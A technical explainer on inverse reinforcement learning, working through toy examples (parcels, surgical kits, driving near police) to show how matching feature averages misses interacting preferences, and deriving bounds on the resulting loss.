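Syed and Schapire's assumption can also help. Suppose the parcels again contain vaccines and cold packs, and the clerk's preference is a pure conjunction, so a parcel earns 1 only if it holds both. A demonstrator who sends both on half the days and nothing on the rest earns ½. Given the same averages of (½, ½), the algorithm always sends both and earns 1, so the predicted gain of ½ is correct this time. Under the original both-or-neither preference, the algorithm also earns 1, the same as the demonstrator. The method works in these cases because adding the second item to a parcel that already holds the first makes it better, whereas adding a second medicine makes a parcel worse.

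If a designer does not want to assume that either medicine is good, Syed and Schapire recommend including each feature together with its negative. They show that v* is then zero and that the algorithm again imitates the demonstrator, but the earlier ambiguity also returns. With equal weights on "A" and "minus A", and on "B" and "minus B", every parcel scores 0 in the first round, so the choice depends on how the software breaks ties. If it picks "A alone", then "B alone" scores highest under the next weights, and a mixture of the two earns 1. If it picks "both", then "nothing" scores highest, and a mixture of those two earns 0.

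## What does maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning do with combinations?

In the one-parcel-a-day example, the Abbeel–Ng algorithm earned 0, ½ or 1 depending on where it started. Ziebart and colleagues proposed maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning in 2008 to remove this kind of arbitrariness. A trajectory τ is the sequence of states and actions in one episode. Among all the probability distributions over trajectories that match the demonstrator's feature expectations, their learner takes the one with the highest entropy. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is:

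H(P) = −Σ P(τ) log P(τ).

Entropy is zero when one trajectory has all the probability, and highest when all trajectories are equally likely. Ziebart and colleagues argue for choosing the highest-entropy distribution that matches the demonstrator's feature expectations, because any other matching distribution would favour some trajectories in a way that the features don't justify.

For the clerk, each parcel is a trajectory. The averages of (½, ½) do not determine the share j of parcels that hold both items. Entropy is highest at j = ¼, where all four kinds of parcel are equally likely, so the learner earns ½ under the both-or-neither preference, while the demonstrator earns 1. The result no longer depends on the starting point, but it is only halfway between those of the best and worst policies that match the averages.

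### Where the exponential form comes from

Let f(τ) be the feature counts of a trajectory and f̃ the demonstrator's average counts. (Discounting changes nothing important here, so the formulas leave it out for now.) The standard way to maximise entropy under constraints is to add a multiplier for each constraint, which gives

−Σ P(τ) log P(τ) + θ·(Σ P(τ) f(τ) − f̃) + λ(Σ P(τ) − 1).

Setting the derivative with respect to P(τ) to zero gives −log P(τ) − 1 + θ·f(τ) + λ = 0, and therefore

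P(τ) = exp(θ·f(τ)) / Z(θ), where Z(θ) = Σ exp(θ·f(τ)).

Entropy is concave and the constraints are linear, so this distribution maximizes entropy subject to them. The multipliers θ serve as reward weights. Trajectories with the same weighted feature total are equally likely, and increasing that total by 1 multiplies a trajectory's probability by e.

To find θ, the learner maximises the average log-probability of the demonstrations, which is θ·f̃ − log Z(θ). The derivative of log Z(θ) is Σ f(τ) exp(θ·f(τ)) / Z(θ), which is the learner's own expected count. The gradient is therefore

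f̃ − E[f(τ)],

the demonstrator's counts minus the learner's. If the demonstrator puts a vaccine in 90% of parcels and the learner starts with a weight of 0, the learner includes one in 50%, so the gradient is 0.4 and the weight rises. It settles at log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, where the two shares are equal.

Maximum-likelihood fitting uses the demonstrations only through their feature averages, f̃. Two demonstrators with the same averages therefore give the same likelihood for every θ, and so produce the same learner. This depends on the reward being linear. Gleave and Toyer point out that the likelihood can also be maximised with a nonlinear reward, such as a neural network, although the feature-matching justification then no longer applies.

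### From 90% to 81%

Suppose that every combination of two yes/no features is equally available, with one trajectory for each. Then Z(θ) = (1 + exp θ₁)(1 + exp θ₂), and the distribution splits into a product:

P(x₁, x₂) = [exp(θ₁x₁) / (1 + exp θ₁)] · [exp(θ₂x₂) / (1 + exp θ₂)].

In the learner's distribution, the two features are independent. If their averages are p and q, both are present with probability pq, however often the demonstrator combines them. A clerk who sends a vaccine and a cold pack together in 90% of parcels and nothing in the rest has an average of 0.9 for each feature. The learner sends both in only 81% of parcels, only the vaccine in 9%, only the cold pack in 9% and nothing in 1%.

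The error grows with the number of features that have to go together. Suppose a hospital sends out surgical kits of ten instruments, and a kit is useless unless it is complete. The demonstrator packs all ten instruments 90% of the time and none otherwise. The learner includes each instrument independently with probability 0.9, so only about 35% of its kits (0.9¹⁰) are complete. Another 39% lack exactly one instrument. The demonstrator and the learner both average nine instruments per kit.

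Good (1963), in *Maximum Entropy for Hypothesis Formulation, Especially for Multidimensional Contingency Tables*, had already shown that maximising entropy with fixed marginal totals leads to the hypothesis of no interaction. Good treated this as a null hypothesis and supplied significance tests for such hypotheses. A maximum-entropy learner adopts the null hypothesis as its policy without testing it. A test would be easy in the clerk's case. If the items were independent, 18% of parcels would hold exactly one item, and the chance of seeing no such parcel in 100 would be about two in a billion.

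### What the environment adds

Usually some combinations are easier to produce than others. If N(x) trajectories produce the combination x, each has a probability proportional to exp(θ·x), so

P(x) = N(x) exp(θ·x) / Z(θ).

For two features, a standard measure of association is P(both) P(neither) divided by P(only x) P(only y), which equals 1 when the features are independent. In this ratio the weights cancel, which leaves

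N(both) N(neither) / [N(only x) N(only y)].

Any association between the features in the learner's behaviour therefore comes from the environment and not from the demonstrator.

Suppose the clerk can choose between several box sizes, which are not in the feature list. The demonstrator still sends both items on half the days and nothing on the rest.

| Box sizes for: both, vaccine only, cold pack only, nothing | Learned weights: vaccine, cold pack | Learner sends both | Learner earns |
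|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 1, 1, 1, 4 | log 2, log 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 1, 4, 1, 1 | −log 2, log 2 | 1/6 | 1/3 |

In the second row, multiplying each count by its exponential gives 1 × 4 for both, 1 × 2 for each lone item and 4 × 1 for nothing. The total is 12, so each item is present in 6/12 of parcels, as required, and both are present in 4/12. The demonstrator's behaviour and preferences are the same in every row, but the vaccine has a negative weight in the last row because the weights only compensate for the supply of boxes.

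People don't seem to choose in this way. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, showed participants two equally short routes around an obstacle, one on each side. Of those who chose one of these two routes, 47.5% went left. A separate group saw two additional routes on the right, similar to the original right-hand route. The exponential model counts each route as a separate option, so it predicts that the share going left would fall to 23%, but 41% of the group went left. Bobu and colleagues propose dividing each trajectory's weight by a measure of how many others have similar features. For trajectories with identical features, this correction cancels N(x). It would return the clerk's results in the second and third rows to those in the first, so the learner would again pack the two items independently.

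Ziebart and colleagues tested their original method on taxi trips in Pittsburgh, where the road network determined which combinations were available. They described each route with 22 counts, such as miles on interstates, miles at high speed and the number of hard left turns. On 7,403 trips not used in training, the method's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's actual route, compared with 72.4% for a prediction based on travel time alone. This is good evidence that additive weights can predict routes, but weaker evidence about combinations, because a mile of interstate usually has a high speed limit whether or not the driver cares about the combination.

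### Entropy when outcomes are partly random

The exponential formula assumes a deterministic environment, in which choosing actions amounts to choosing a trajectory. In 2008, Ziebart and colleagues extended it to random environments with an approximation that assumed the randomness had little effect on behaviour. Gleave and Toyer show how this can fail, using an example in which an agent can take a long, safe path to a goal worth 1, or a shortcut that reaches the goal half the time and otherwise ends in a state worth −100. The formula treats the lucky outcome as something the agent can choose with a penalty of log 2. If the discount factor is small enough, the model therefore predicts that the agent will take the shortcut, even though the safe path has the higher expected return at any discount factor.

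Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, solved this problem by counting only the randomness in the agent's actions, given what the agent knows when it acts. With discounting restored, the causal entropy of a policy is

E[ −Σ γᵗ log π(aₜ|sₜ) ].

The policy that maximises it while matching the feature expectations satisfies

Q(s, a) = θ·φ(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)],

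V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a), summed over the actions,

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)),

where s′ is the next state. This is ordinary planning, except that a "soft" maximum over actions replaces the value of the best action. The gradient is still the demonstrator's counts minus the learner's. In a deterministic environment, causal entropy and ordinary entropy lead to the same policy.

### Driving fast near the police

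Suppose police are near in 20% of time steps, at random and regardless of how anyone drives. The demonstrator drives fast exactly when police are not near. The features "police" and "fast" then have averages of 0.2 and 0.8.

In the equations above, the expected value of the next state is the same whether the learner drives fast or slowly, so it cancels. The weight on "police" also cancels, because it applies to both actions. That leaves

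π(fast|s) = exp(θ_fast) / (1 + exp(θ_fast)),

which is the same with and without police. To match the average for "fast", this probability must be 0.8, so θ_fast is log 4, or about 1.39. The last column of the table shows what happens if a designer takes the learned reward and runs the optimal policy for it. Since "fast" has a positive weight, that policy always drives fast.

| Share of time steps | Demonstrator | Maximum-entropy learner | Optimal policy for the learned reward |
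|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, police near | 0% | 16% | 20% |
| Slow, police near | 20% | 4% | 0% |
| Fast, no police | 80% | 64% | 80% |
| Slow, no police | 0% | 16% | 0% |
| Same choice as the demonstrator | 100% | 68% | 80% |

The maximum-entropy learner matches both averages but speeds past the police in 16% of steps, and some other policies that match both averages do worse. The optimal policy always drives fast, even near the police. It agrees with the demonstrator more often than the learner does, but it no longer matches the average for "fast". Suppose the reward per step is 1 for driving fast on a clear road, 0 for driving slowly, and −c for speeding near the police. The average reward is then 0.8 for the demonstrator, 0.64 − 0.16c for the learner, and 0.8 − 0.2c for the always-fast policy. Always driving fast is better than the learner's policy if c is less than 4 and worse if c is more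 than 4, in which case both are worse than never driving fast.

Gleave and Toyer explain that the entropy term lets the method treat a demonstrator's suboptimal actions as random mistakes, which is sensible for humans because they do make mistakes. In the police example, however, the real driver made no mistakes, but the model describes a driver who likes speed and accidentally fails to drive fast in 20% of steps. A poor model of mistakes can leave a lasting error in the learned reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) considers several suboptimal demonstrators and a maximum-entropy estimator that is given each one's level of suboptimality. It proves that the estimator's mismatch with the correct set of rewards can stay constant even when the bound for the paper's own method becomes arbitrarily small.

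A linear learner can still behave differently near the police if its actions have different consequences there. If speeding near them led to a traffic stop, and so to a period of not driving fast, the expected value of the next state would no longer cancel. The learner would then speed less often near the police than elsewhere, even though its reward has no term for the combination. This difference would disappear in a transfer environment without traffic stops.

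Researchers use learned rewards in both of the ways shown in the table. *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rusu, Praturu and colleagues, 2026) evaluates each reward with both its optimal policy and the random policy from the soft equations. The paper also fits several kinds of reward to visitors' paths through a museum gallery, and measures how much the effect of being near one exhibit depends on the distance to another. For a linear reward this interaction is zero by construction, so finding none is not evidence about the visitors. In one of the nonlinear models, which bases the reward on distances in a curved space, the interactions were larger for pairs of exhibits that the same visitors tended to approach.

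Running the optimal policy for a learned reward works well in some settings. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey trained their method on five noisy demonstrations of a simulated helicopter trying to hover, and the optimal controller for the learned cost did better than the demonstrations under the true cost. This improvement was not guaranteed, but they explain that the controller had to do at least as well as the demonstrations because the true cost was quadratic and the learner matched quadratic moments, which include the average products of pairs of state variables. The learner was therefore matching every combination that affected the cost.

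### Why the log-loss guarantee doesn't protect reward

Maximum entropy is best defended as a way to make predictions. Suppose a forecaster assigns probabilities to the demonstrator's possible actions. The log loss is −log of the probability assigned to the action that occurs, so it is high when the forecaster thought that action unlikely. Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, explain that if the forecaster knows only certain averages, the maximum-entropy distribution minimises the worst-case expected log loss.

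The proof is short. Write the maximum-entropy distribution as P*(x) = exp(θ·x) / Z(θ), and let P be any distribution with the same averages. The expected log loss of P* when the truth is P is

E[−log P*(x)] = log Z(θ) − θ·E[x].

The expected loss of forecasting P* depends on the true distribution P only through the feature averages, so it is the same for every P that matches them. Since P* is itself one of the matching distributions, this loss equals its entropy, H(P*). Any other forecast has an expected loss above H(P*) when the truth is P*, so its worst-case expected loss is higher.

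In the police example, the learner forecasts "fast" with probability 0.8, so its loss is 0.22 whenever the demonstrator drives fast and 1.61 whenever the demonstrator drives slowly. The average loss is 0.50 for every demonstrator who drives fast in 80% of steps, whether they slow down for the police or speed up. A forecaster who was certain that the demonstrator slows down for the police would have a loss of 0 if right and an infinite loss if wrong. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey extend the guarantee to sequences of actions and use it as one of their main arguments for causal entropy. More recently, *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* describes the maximum-causal-entropy policy as the "least biased explanation of the data".

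The proof works because log P*(x) is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, so matching the feature averages fixes its expected value. The same step fails for the true reward if that reward lies outside the feature span. The guarantee of equal reward has to come from the matching rather than from this proof. *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, 2010) attributes the guarantee to matching, citing Abbeel and Ng, whose argument requires a linear reward.

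Hedging also has different consequences for a learner that forecasts the demonstrator's driving and one that does the driving. A learner that forecasts an 80% chance of speeding near the police incurs only a limited log loss when the demonstrator slows down, but one that acts on that same probability speeds past the police 80% of the time.

Grünwald and Dawid show that a different loss function generally calls for a different kind of entropy, and so for a different choice of policy. Suppose, for example, that the aim is to match the demonstrator's action as often as possible. Always driving fast matches every demonstrator who has the given averages in 80% of steps, while the maximum-entropy policy matches them in only 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. Maximum entropy is therefore not the safest choice even for this simple measure of imitation, although the demonstrator clearly did not want to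 drive fast all the time.

Grünwald and Dawid take no position on whether maximum entropy is a good principle of inference, and they warn that all worst-case reasoning has problems. Here the main problem is that maximum entropy guards against every demonstrator with the observed averages, including those who speed up near the police, even though the demonstrations may already have ruled most of them out. After 1,000 steps, the learner has seen about 200 with police nearby, and the driver was slow in all of them. A forecaster that counted how often the driver is fast in each situation would have a log loss close to zero, compared with 0.50 for the maximum-entropy forecast.

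## How large can the loss be?

The maximum-entropy learner in the police example makes the demonstrator's choice in 68% of steps, and other policies with the same averages do worse. Abbeel and Ng consider a true reward that is a weighted sum of the features, plus a constant, plus a residual e(s) that the features can't express. They say the learner then does worse than the demonstrator by at most a fixed multiple of the largest residual. They don't work out the multiple, but the derivation takes only one line.

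Write ‖e‖∞ for the largest absolute value of the residual in any state. The demonstrator's value minus the learner's is

w·(μ(πᴰ) − μ(πᴸ)) + Eᴰ[Σ γᵗ e(sₜ)] − Eᴸ[Σ γᵗ e(sₜ)] ≤ matching error + 2‖e‖∞/(1−γ).

The first term is the matching error, which is zero for a matched policy. Each expectation is at most ‖e‖∞ times the sum of the discount weights, 1/(1−γ). The factor of 2 arises because the residual can raise the demonstrator's return and lower the learner's at the same time. With γ = 0.99, a residual of 0.01 allows a loss of 2 over the whole run, or 0.02 per step.

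Syed and Schapire's theorem contains the same term, but they measure the residual using only non-negative weights that add up to 1. This restriction is unnecessary when the feature expectations match exactly, because w then multiplies a difference of zero. We can therefore choose the weights and constant that minimize the largest residual. We call this minimum the distance from the reward to the feature span. A matched policy loses at most twice this distance per step.

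More demonstrations reduce only the matching error. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) study a family of methods that includes maximum causal entropy. They prove that, for linear rewards, a measure of the difference between the demonstrator's and the learner's trajectories falls in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. Their result holds even if the true reward isn't linear, but then only the excess over the best policy that a linear reward can produce shrinks. In the police example, that best policy still has a log loss of 0.50 per step.

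The loss can also grow with the length of the task. *Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) shows that when the matched class contains the true reward, the total loss over T steps is at most proportional to T times the per-step matching error. It also gives an example that reaches this rate, in which one wrong action leaves the learner stuck in a bad state for the rest of the episode. A residual adds up over time in the same way.

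### Why the factor of 2 can't be improved

Suppose a policy can produce any mix of feature combinations. Let P(x) be the share of steps in which the demonstrator produces combination x, and Q(x) the learner's share. The largest loss per step is the answer to a linear program, which is a problem of maximising a weighted sum under linear constraints:

maximise Σ (P(x) − Q(x)) R(x)

subject to Σ P(x) = 1, Σ Q(x) = 1, Σ (P(x) − Q(x)) x = 0, and no negative shares.

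The third constraint is the matching condition. Every linear program has a dual, a second program with one variable for each constraint of the first, and the two have the same optimal value. Here the dual is

minimise a + b

subject to w·x − b ≤ R(x) ≤ w·x + a for every combination x.

The dual problem is to find two parallel planes that enclose the reward with the smallest possible vertical gap between them. This gap equals the largest loss. The best linear fit is the plane halfway between them, and its largest error, which is the reward's distance to the feature span, is half the gap. The largest loss is therefore exactly twice that distance. In the worst case, the demonstrator uses only combinations whose reward lies on the upper plane, and the learner uses only combinations on the lower one.

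Cryptographers use the same fact to study secret sharing. Williamson (2021), in *Sharp indistinguishability bounds from non-uniform approximations*, considers two distributions over n yes/no values that look the same to anyone who sees at most j of the values. By linear-programming duality, a function's average can differ by 2ε between two such distributions exactly when no polynomial of degree j fits the function with an error below ε. Feature-expectation matching is the case j = 1, so the learner, like someone who holds one share of a secret, can't tell the two distributions apart.

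The result also holds for a single continuous feature. *Minimax Off-Policy Evaluation for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) states it for distributions on an interval, and *Minimax rates of entropy estimation on large alphabets via best polynomial approximation* (2014) gives a short proof. Suppose a car's speed x ranges from 0 to 1 and its fuel cost is x². The best linear fit is x − ⅛, with a maximum error of ⅛. A demonstrator who always drives at ½ has a fuel cost of ¼. A learner who spends half the time at 0 and half at 1 has the same average speed but an average fuel cost of ½, so the loss is ¼, twice the maximum error.

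### From half the reward to all of it

The best linear fit to a pure conjunction of two features x and y, such as a vaccine and a cold pack in the same parcel, is −¼ + x/2 + y/2.

| Parcel | Reward | Linear fit | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | ¾ | +¼ |
| Vaccine only | 0 | ¼ | −¼ |
| Cold pack only | 0 | ¼ | −¼ |
| Neither | 0 | −¼ | +¼ |

The largest residual is ¼, so a matched policy loses at most ½ per parcel. The clerk's case reaches this limit. A demonstrator who alternates full and empty parcels earns ½ per parcel on average, while a learner who alternates the two single items earns 0. No other linear fit can have a smaller maximum error, because that would rule out a loss of ½.

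Any reward on two yes/no features x and y is a linear part plus a coefficient times xy, so the largest loss is half the absolute value of that coefficient. For the both-or-neither preference, the coefficient is 2 and the largest loss is 1, the full difference between the best and worst parcels. The best linear fit is then the constant ½, which gives every parcel the same score.

The maximum loss also grows with the number of features in the conjunction. Suppose a reward of 1 requires all n features, and give each feature a weight of 1/n. If s features are present, their weighted sum is s/n. The reward minus this sum is 0 when all n are present and −s/n otherwise, so it always lies between −(n−1)/n and 0. Matching feature expectations gives the demonstrator and learner the same expected weighted sum, so their expected rewards differ by at most 1 − 1/n. The loss reaches this limit when the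 demonstrator includes all n features with probability 1 − 1/n and none otherwise, while the learner always leaves out exactly one feature, chosen uniformly at random.

For the surgical kits of ten instruments, this means the demonstrator can send complete kits 90% of the time while the learner never sends one, even though each instrument is in 90% of kits in both cases. The maximum-entropy learner does much better than this worst case, completing about 35% of its kits.

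### The range for given averages

The figures above use whichever averages allow the largest loss. For particular averages p and q, the joint frequency j can take any value that leaves none of the four shares j, p − j, q − j and 1 − p − q + j negative, so

max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ j ≤ min(p, q).

These are the Fréchet bounds. The distance between them is the smallest of p, q, 1 − p and 1 − q, and the largest loss is this distance times the absolute value of the coefficient of xy. When p = q = ½, the distance is ½, which gives the earlier results. When p = q = 0.9, it is only 0.1, because two items that are each in nearly every parcel must usually appear together.

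Common features offer less protection when a task needs many of them. With n features, all of them are present at most as often as the rarest one, and at least 1 minus the sum of the shares in which each is missing (or 0, if that is negative). If every instrument is in 90% of kits, the results are:

| Instruments in a kit | Most complete kits | Maximum-entropy learner | Fewest complete kits | Largest loss |
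|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 81% | 80% | 0.1 |
| 5 | 90% | 59% | 50% | 0.4 |
| 10 | 90% | 35% | 0% | 0.9 |

With two instruments, the maximum-entropy learner loses almost as much as any policy that matches the demonstrator's feature averages can. Its loss is small only because matching those averages rules out a large one.

A designer who suspects that the demonstrator's preferences depend on a particular combination of features can calculate this range from the feature averages alone. The designer can then measure how often the combination occurs in the demonstrations. Subtracting the lower limit of the range from that frequency gives the most that a matched policy could lose.

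### What the environment allows

The worst-case loss is often smaller than the residual bound, because few environments let a policy produce every mix of feature combinations. In the drive across the city, the extra penalty of 0.5 for a stop sign on a fast road is 0.125 from the feature span. The bound therefore allows a loss of 2 × 0.125/0.1 = 2.5, about eight times the 0.303 that the demonstrator earns. The actual loss is zero, because with only routes A and B available, a learner can match the feature expectations of 1.45 and 0.855 only by taking each route half the time, as the demonstrator does.

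A linear program over occupancy measures finds the exact worst case for a given environment, demonstrator and true reward. Write ρ(s, a) for the learner's discounted visits to each state–action pair and α(s) for the probability of starting in state s. Then

minimise Σ ρ(s, a) R(s, a)

subject to

Σₐ ρ(s, a) = α(s) + γ Σ ρ(s′, a′) P(s | s′, a′) for every state s,

Σ ρ(s, a) φ(s, a) = μ(πᴰ), and ρ(s, a) ≥ 0.

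The first constraint requires visits to a state to equal the starts there plus the discounted arrivals. The second requires feature expectations to match the demonstrator's. Syed and colleagues prove that any non-negative ρ that satisfies the first constraint is the occupancy measure of some policy. The program's solution therefore gives the worst policy that matches, and the loss is the demonstrator's value minus that policy's value.

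The program needs one variable for every state–action pair. Abbeel and Ng mentioned programs of this kind as a possible basis for a learning algorithm, but expected exact solutions to be feasible only in small environments. The program also needs the true reward, so a designer can use it to test a suspected preference, such as a dislike of speeding near the police, but not to discover one that nobody has thought of.

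In the police example, police are near in 20% of steps, and the demonstrator drives fast in exactly the other 80%. Let f, from 0 to 0.2, be the share of all steps in which the learner speeds near the police. To match the demonstrator's average for "fast", the learner must drive fast on a clear road in 0.8 − f of all steps. It then makes the demonstrator's choice in (0.2 − f) + (0.8 − f) = 1 − 2f of steps. Agreement is lowest, at 60%, when f = 0.2. The learner then speeds every time police are near and drives slowly in a quarter of the steps without them.

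Suppose again that driving fast earns 1 on a clear road and −c near the police. This learner then loses 0.2(1 + c) per step compared with the demonstrator. With c = 4, it earns −0.2 while the demonstrator earns 0.8. The Fréchet bounds give the same loss, because the learner can choose either speed in any situation. If police were near half the time and the demonstrator drove fast only when they weren't, a matched policy could choose the opposite speed from the demonstrator at every step.

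Now suppose that speeding near the police always leads to a traffic stop, which takes up the next step. During a stop, "police" is 1 and "fast" is 0. In all other steps, police are near 20% of the time, as before. Any speeding near the police raises the average for "police" above 0.2, so a matched policy never speeds near them. To reach an average of 0.8 for "fast", it must drive fast whenever police are not near. Every matched policy therefore copies the demonstrator exactly. No feature describes the bad combination, but its consequences change an average that the learner compares.

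Duality gives another way to find the worst case over all demonstrators in an environment. We can subtract any weighted sum of the features from the true reward, then measure the gap in value between the best and worst policies under the reward that remains. Two policies with equal feature expectations earn the same from the subtracted part, so their true values can't differ by more than this gap. The smallest gap over all choices of weights is exactly the largest possible loss.

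To check this in the original police example, without traffic stops, suppose the reward is 1 for making the demonstrator's choice and 0 otherwise, and subtract 1 for driving fast. On a clear road, both speeds are worth 0. Near the police, driving slowly is worth 1 and driving fast is worth −1. The best and worst policies differ by 2 in a fifth of the steps, which averages 0.4 per step. This equals the difference between 100% and 60% agreement with the demonstrator.

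The gap is small if the remaining reward depends on things that policies hardly affect. *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower* (2026) describes a continuous control test in which fixing the weights of the three least active features at 1, when the true values were 8, 3 and 8, caused almost no loss. This supports the general principle, but the test used wrong weights rather than missing combinations, so it doesn't measure the loss from an interaction.

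### Teaching risk

*Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla, 2018) derives a bound on the loss when a demonstrator and a learner use different features. It assumes that the true reward is linear in the demonstrator's features φ(s), with a weight vector w of length 1. The learner sees only Aφ(s), where A is a matrix that may drop or blend some features. A conjunction fits this framework if we treat xy as a third feature that the demonstrator uses and the learner can't see.

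Some differences between feature expectations are invisible to the learner because A turns them into zero. The set of all such differences is the kernel of A. Haug and colleagues define the teaching risk as

risk = max w·v, over all v in the kernel of A with length at most 1.

This is the length of the part of w that lies in the kernel. It is 0 if the reward doesn't depend on anything hidden, and 1 if it depends only on what is hidden.

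Their Theorem 1 supposes that the learner matches the demonstrator to within ε in the features it sees. The difference between their true values is then less than

ε/σ(A) + risk × diameter.

The diameter is the largest distance between the true feature expectations of any two policies, and σ(A) is the smallest factor by which A scales the length of a vector perpendicular to its kernel. If A only drops features, σ(A) is 1. To prove the theorem, Haug and colleagues write the difference between the two policies' feature expectations as the sum of a visible part and a hidden part. The visible part is shorter than ε/σ(A) and, because w has length 1, changes the value by at most that amount. The hidden part is no longer than the diameter, and each unit of its length changes the value by at most the risk.

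The parcels' full feature vectors (x, y, xy) are (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1), and the learner sees only the first two entries. When w is scaled to length 1, the risk is the absolute value of the weight on xy. The diameter per parcel is √3, the distance from an empty parcel to a full one.

| True reward | Teaching risk | Bound for an exact match | Largest actual loss | Best parcel minus worst |
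|---|---|---|---|---|
| xy | 1 | 1.73 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| (−x − y + 2xy)/√6 | 0.82 | 1.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| (2x + 2y + xy)/3 | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.17 | 1.67 |

The second row is the both-or-neither preference, rescaled and without its constant. A bound is vacuous if it is at least as large as the difference in value between the best and worst policies, since no learner could lose more than that. The bounds in the first two rows are vacuous. In the third row, the weights are (2, 2, 1)/3, so most of the reward comes from the separate items and the bound rules out the worst outcomes. With a risk of 1, the bound is always vacuous, because no two policies can differ in value by more than the diameter when w has length 1.

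The bound is loose because it lets the hidden feature change by the whole diameter while the visible ones stay fixed. By the Fréchet bounds, the average of xy can change by at most ½ when the averages of x and y are fixed. For exact matches, Haug and colleagues also give a sharper inequality that uses the actual distance between the two policies. With a distance of ½, it gives the exact losses in the table.

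### Choosing what to demonstrate and what to teach

If the learner can't see everything that affects the reward, the best behaviour may not be the best demonstration. Haug and colleagues illustrate this with a row of five cells, worth −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 from left to right (before rescaling). An agent starts in a random cell and moves one cell left or right at each step. The learner can only tell whether the agent is in the middle cell. That cell is worth 0, so the entire reward is hidden and the teaching risk is 1.

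The optimal policy moves right and then alternates between the last two cells, averaging 0.75 per step in the long run. Its mirror image moves left and averages −0.75, but visits the middle cell just as often. A demonstrator who alternates between the middle cell and the one to its right averages 0.25. The only other deterministic policy that matches this demonstration alternates between the middle cell and the one to its left, and averages −0.25. Among deterministic policies, the worst case is therefore less bad when the learner matches the poorer demonstration.

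The clerk with a both-or-neither preference could give a safer demonstration without losing any reward. Sending both items every day earns 1, the same as alternating full parcels with empty ones, but it gives feature averages of (1, 1), which the learner can match only by sending both items every day. A demonstrator who knows how the learner works could remove the ambiguity this way, though most people who provide demonstrations don't know that they should.

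Haug and colleagues also ask whether the learner could notice that something is missing. They prove in Proposition 1 that if the teaching risk is above zero, a policy that is optimal for the true reward is suboptimal for every reward the learner can consider. The proof assumes that the set of achievable feature expectations has a smooth boundary. In an environment with finitely many states and actions, that set has flat faces and corners, and the conclusion can fail. If the clerk's true reward is xy, always sending both items is optimal, but it is also optimal for the linear reward x + y, even though the risk is 1. The learner can therefore explain the demonstrator's behavior with a linear reward even when the demonstrator cares only about the combination.

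Theorem 2 gives a limit in the other direction. For some reward of the learner's kind, with weights of length 1, the truly optimal policy falls short of the best by at most

diameter × ‖A‖ × risk / √(1 − risk²),

where ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which A stretches a vector. A small risk means that optimal behaviour looks nearly optimal to the learner, but the limit grows without bound as the risk approaches 1.

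Since demonstrations alone can't guarantee good performance when the risk is high, Haug and colleagues let the demonstrator teach features too. For a robot, this could mean installing a sensor. In each round of their algorithm, TRGREEDY, the demonstrator picks from a fixed list the feature that reduces the teaching risk most, and the learner then tries to match the demonstrator's expectations for all the features it now has. The list has to be limited because a demonstrator who could teach any feature would teach the true reward as a single feature and bring the risk to zero.

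Haug and colleagues tested these ideas in grid worlds, using the projection version of the Abbeel–Ng algorithm as the learner. The first test used a 20 × 20 grid divided into 100 blocks, each with its own feature and a random reward weight. They gave learners random matrices A with between 1 and 100 rows, five for each number of rows, and compared each learner's performance with its teaching risk. Performance varied less as the risk fell. But learners often did well even when the risk was fairly high, especially with little discounting. Haug and colleagues conclude that the Theorem 1 bound is generally too pessimistic. They suggest that with little discounting, a learner needs to know only where one good block is, even if it is far away.

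In a smaller grid with a few valuable blocks and a few obstacles, TRGREEDY usually taught the feature for one of the valuable blocks first. Another test compared three ways of choosing from 70 random features, with results averaged over 100 grids. TRGREEDY did much better than choosing at random, and slightly worse than a method that simulated the learner's training with each remaining feature in turn and picked the one that gave the best performance. That method was much slower and requires knowing which algorithm the learner uses. TRGREEDY needs only the true weights and the kernel of A.

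None of these experiments involved interacting preferences, because each position belongs to exactly one block and two block features are never present together. The results show that teaching risk is a useful guide to which hidden features matter, provided the demonstrator can state the true weights. For the clerk, TRGREEDY would teach xy immediately, but only if someone had already put xy on the list.

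## When does matching averages do little harm, and are real preferences like that?

For two yes/no features x and y, a matched policy's loss is the coefficient of xy times the difference between how often the features occur together under the demonstrator's policy and under the learner's. Matching is therefore safe if either the coefficient or the difference has to be small, as it does in several ordinary circumstances.

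### When the loss has to be small

Averages near 0 or 1 leave the joint frequency little room to vary. If two features are each present 99% of the time, each is missing 1% of the time, so both are present between 98% and 99% of the time. These limits, the Fréchet bounds, are just as tight when only one of the two averages is extreme.

| Feature averages | Both present, at least | Both present, at most | Largest loss if the coefficient is 1 |
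|---|---|---|---|
| 99% and 99% | 98% | 99% | 0.01 |
| 99% and 50% | 49% | 50% | 0.01 |
| 50% and 50% | 0% | 50% | 0.50 |
| 1% and 1% | 0% | 1% | 0.01 |

The last row is less reassuring than it looks. Suppose the clerk sends a vaccine and a cold pack together in one parcel out of a hundred, and the other parcels are empty. A learner who splits the items loses 0.01 per parcel, which is all the demonstrator earned. Rare combinations can also be very harmful. If one carries a penalty of 1,000 each time it occurs, a learner who produces it in 1% of steps loses 10 per step compared with a demonstrator who never does. As with the surgical kits, the protection also weakens as the number of features grows. A hundred features that are each present 99% of the time may never all be present at once.

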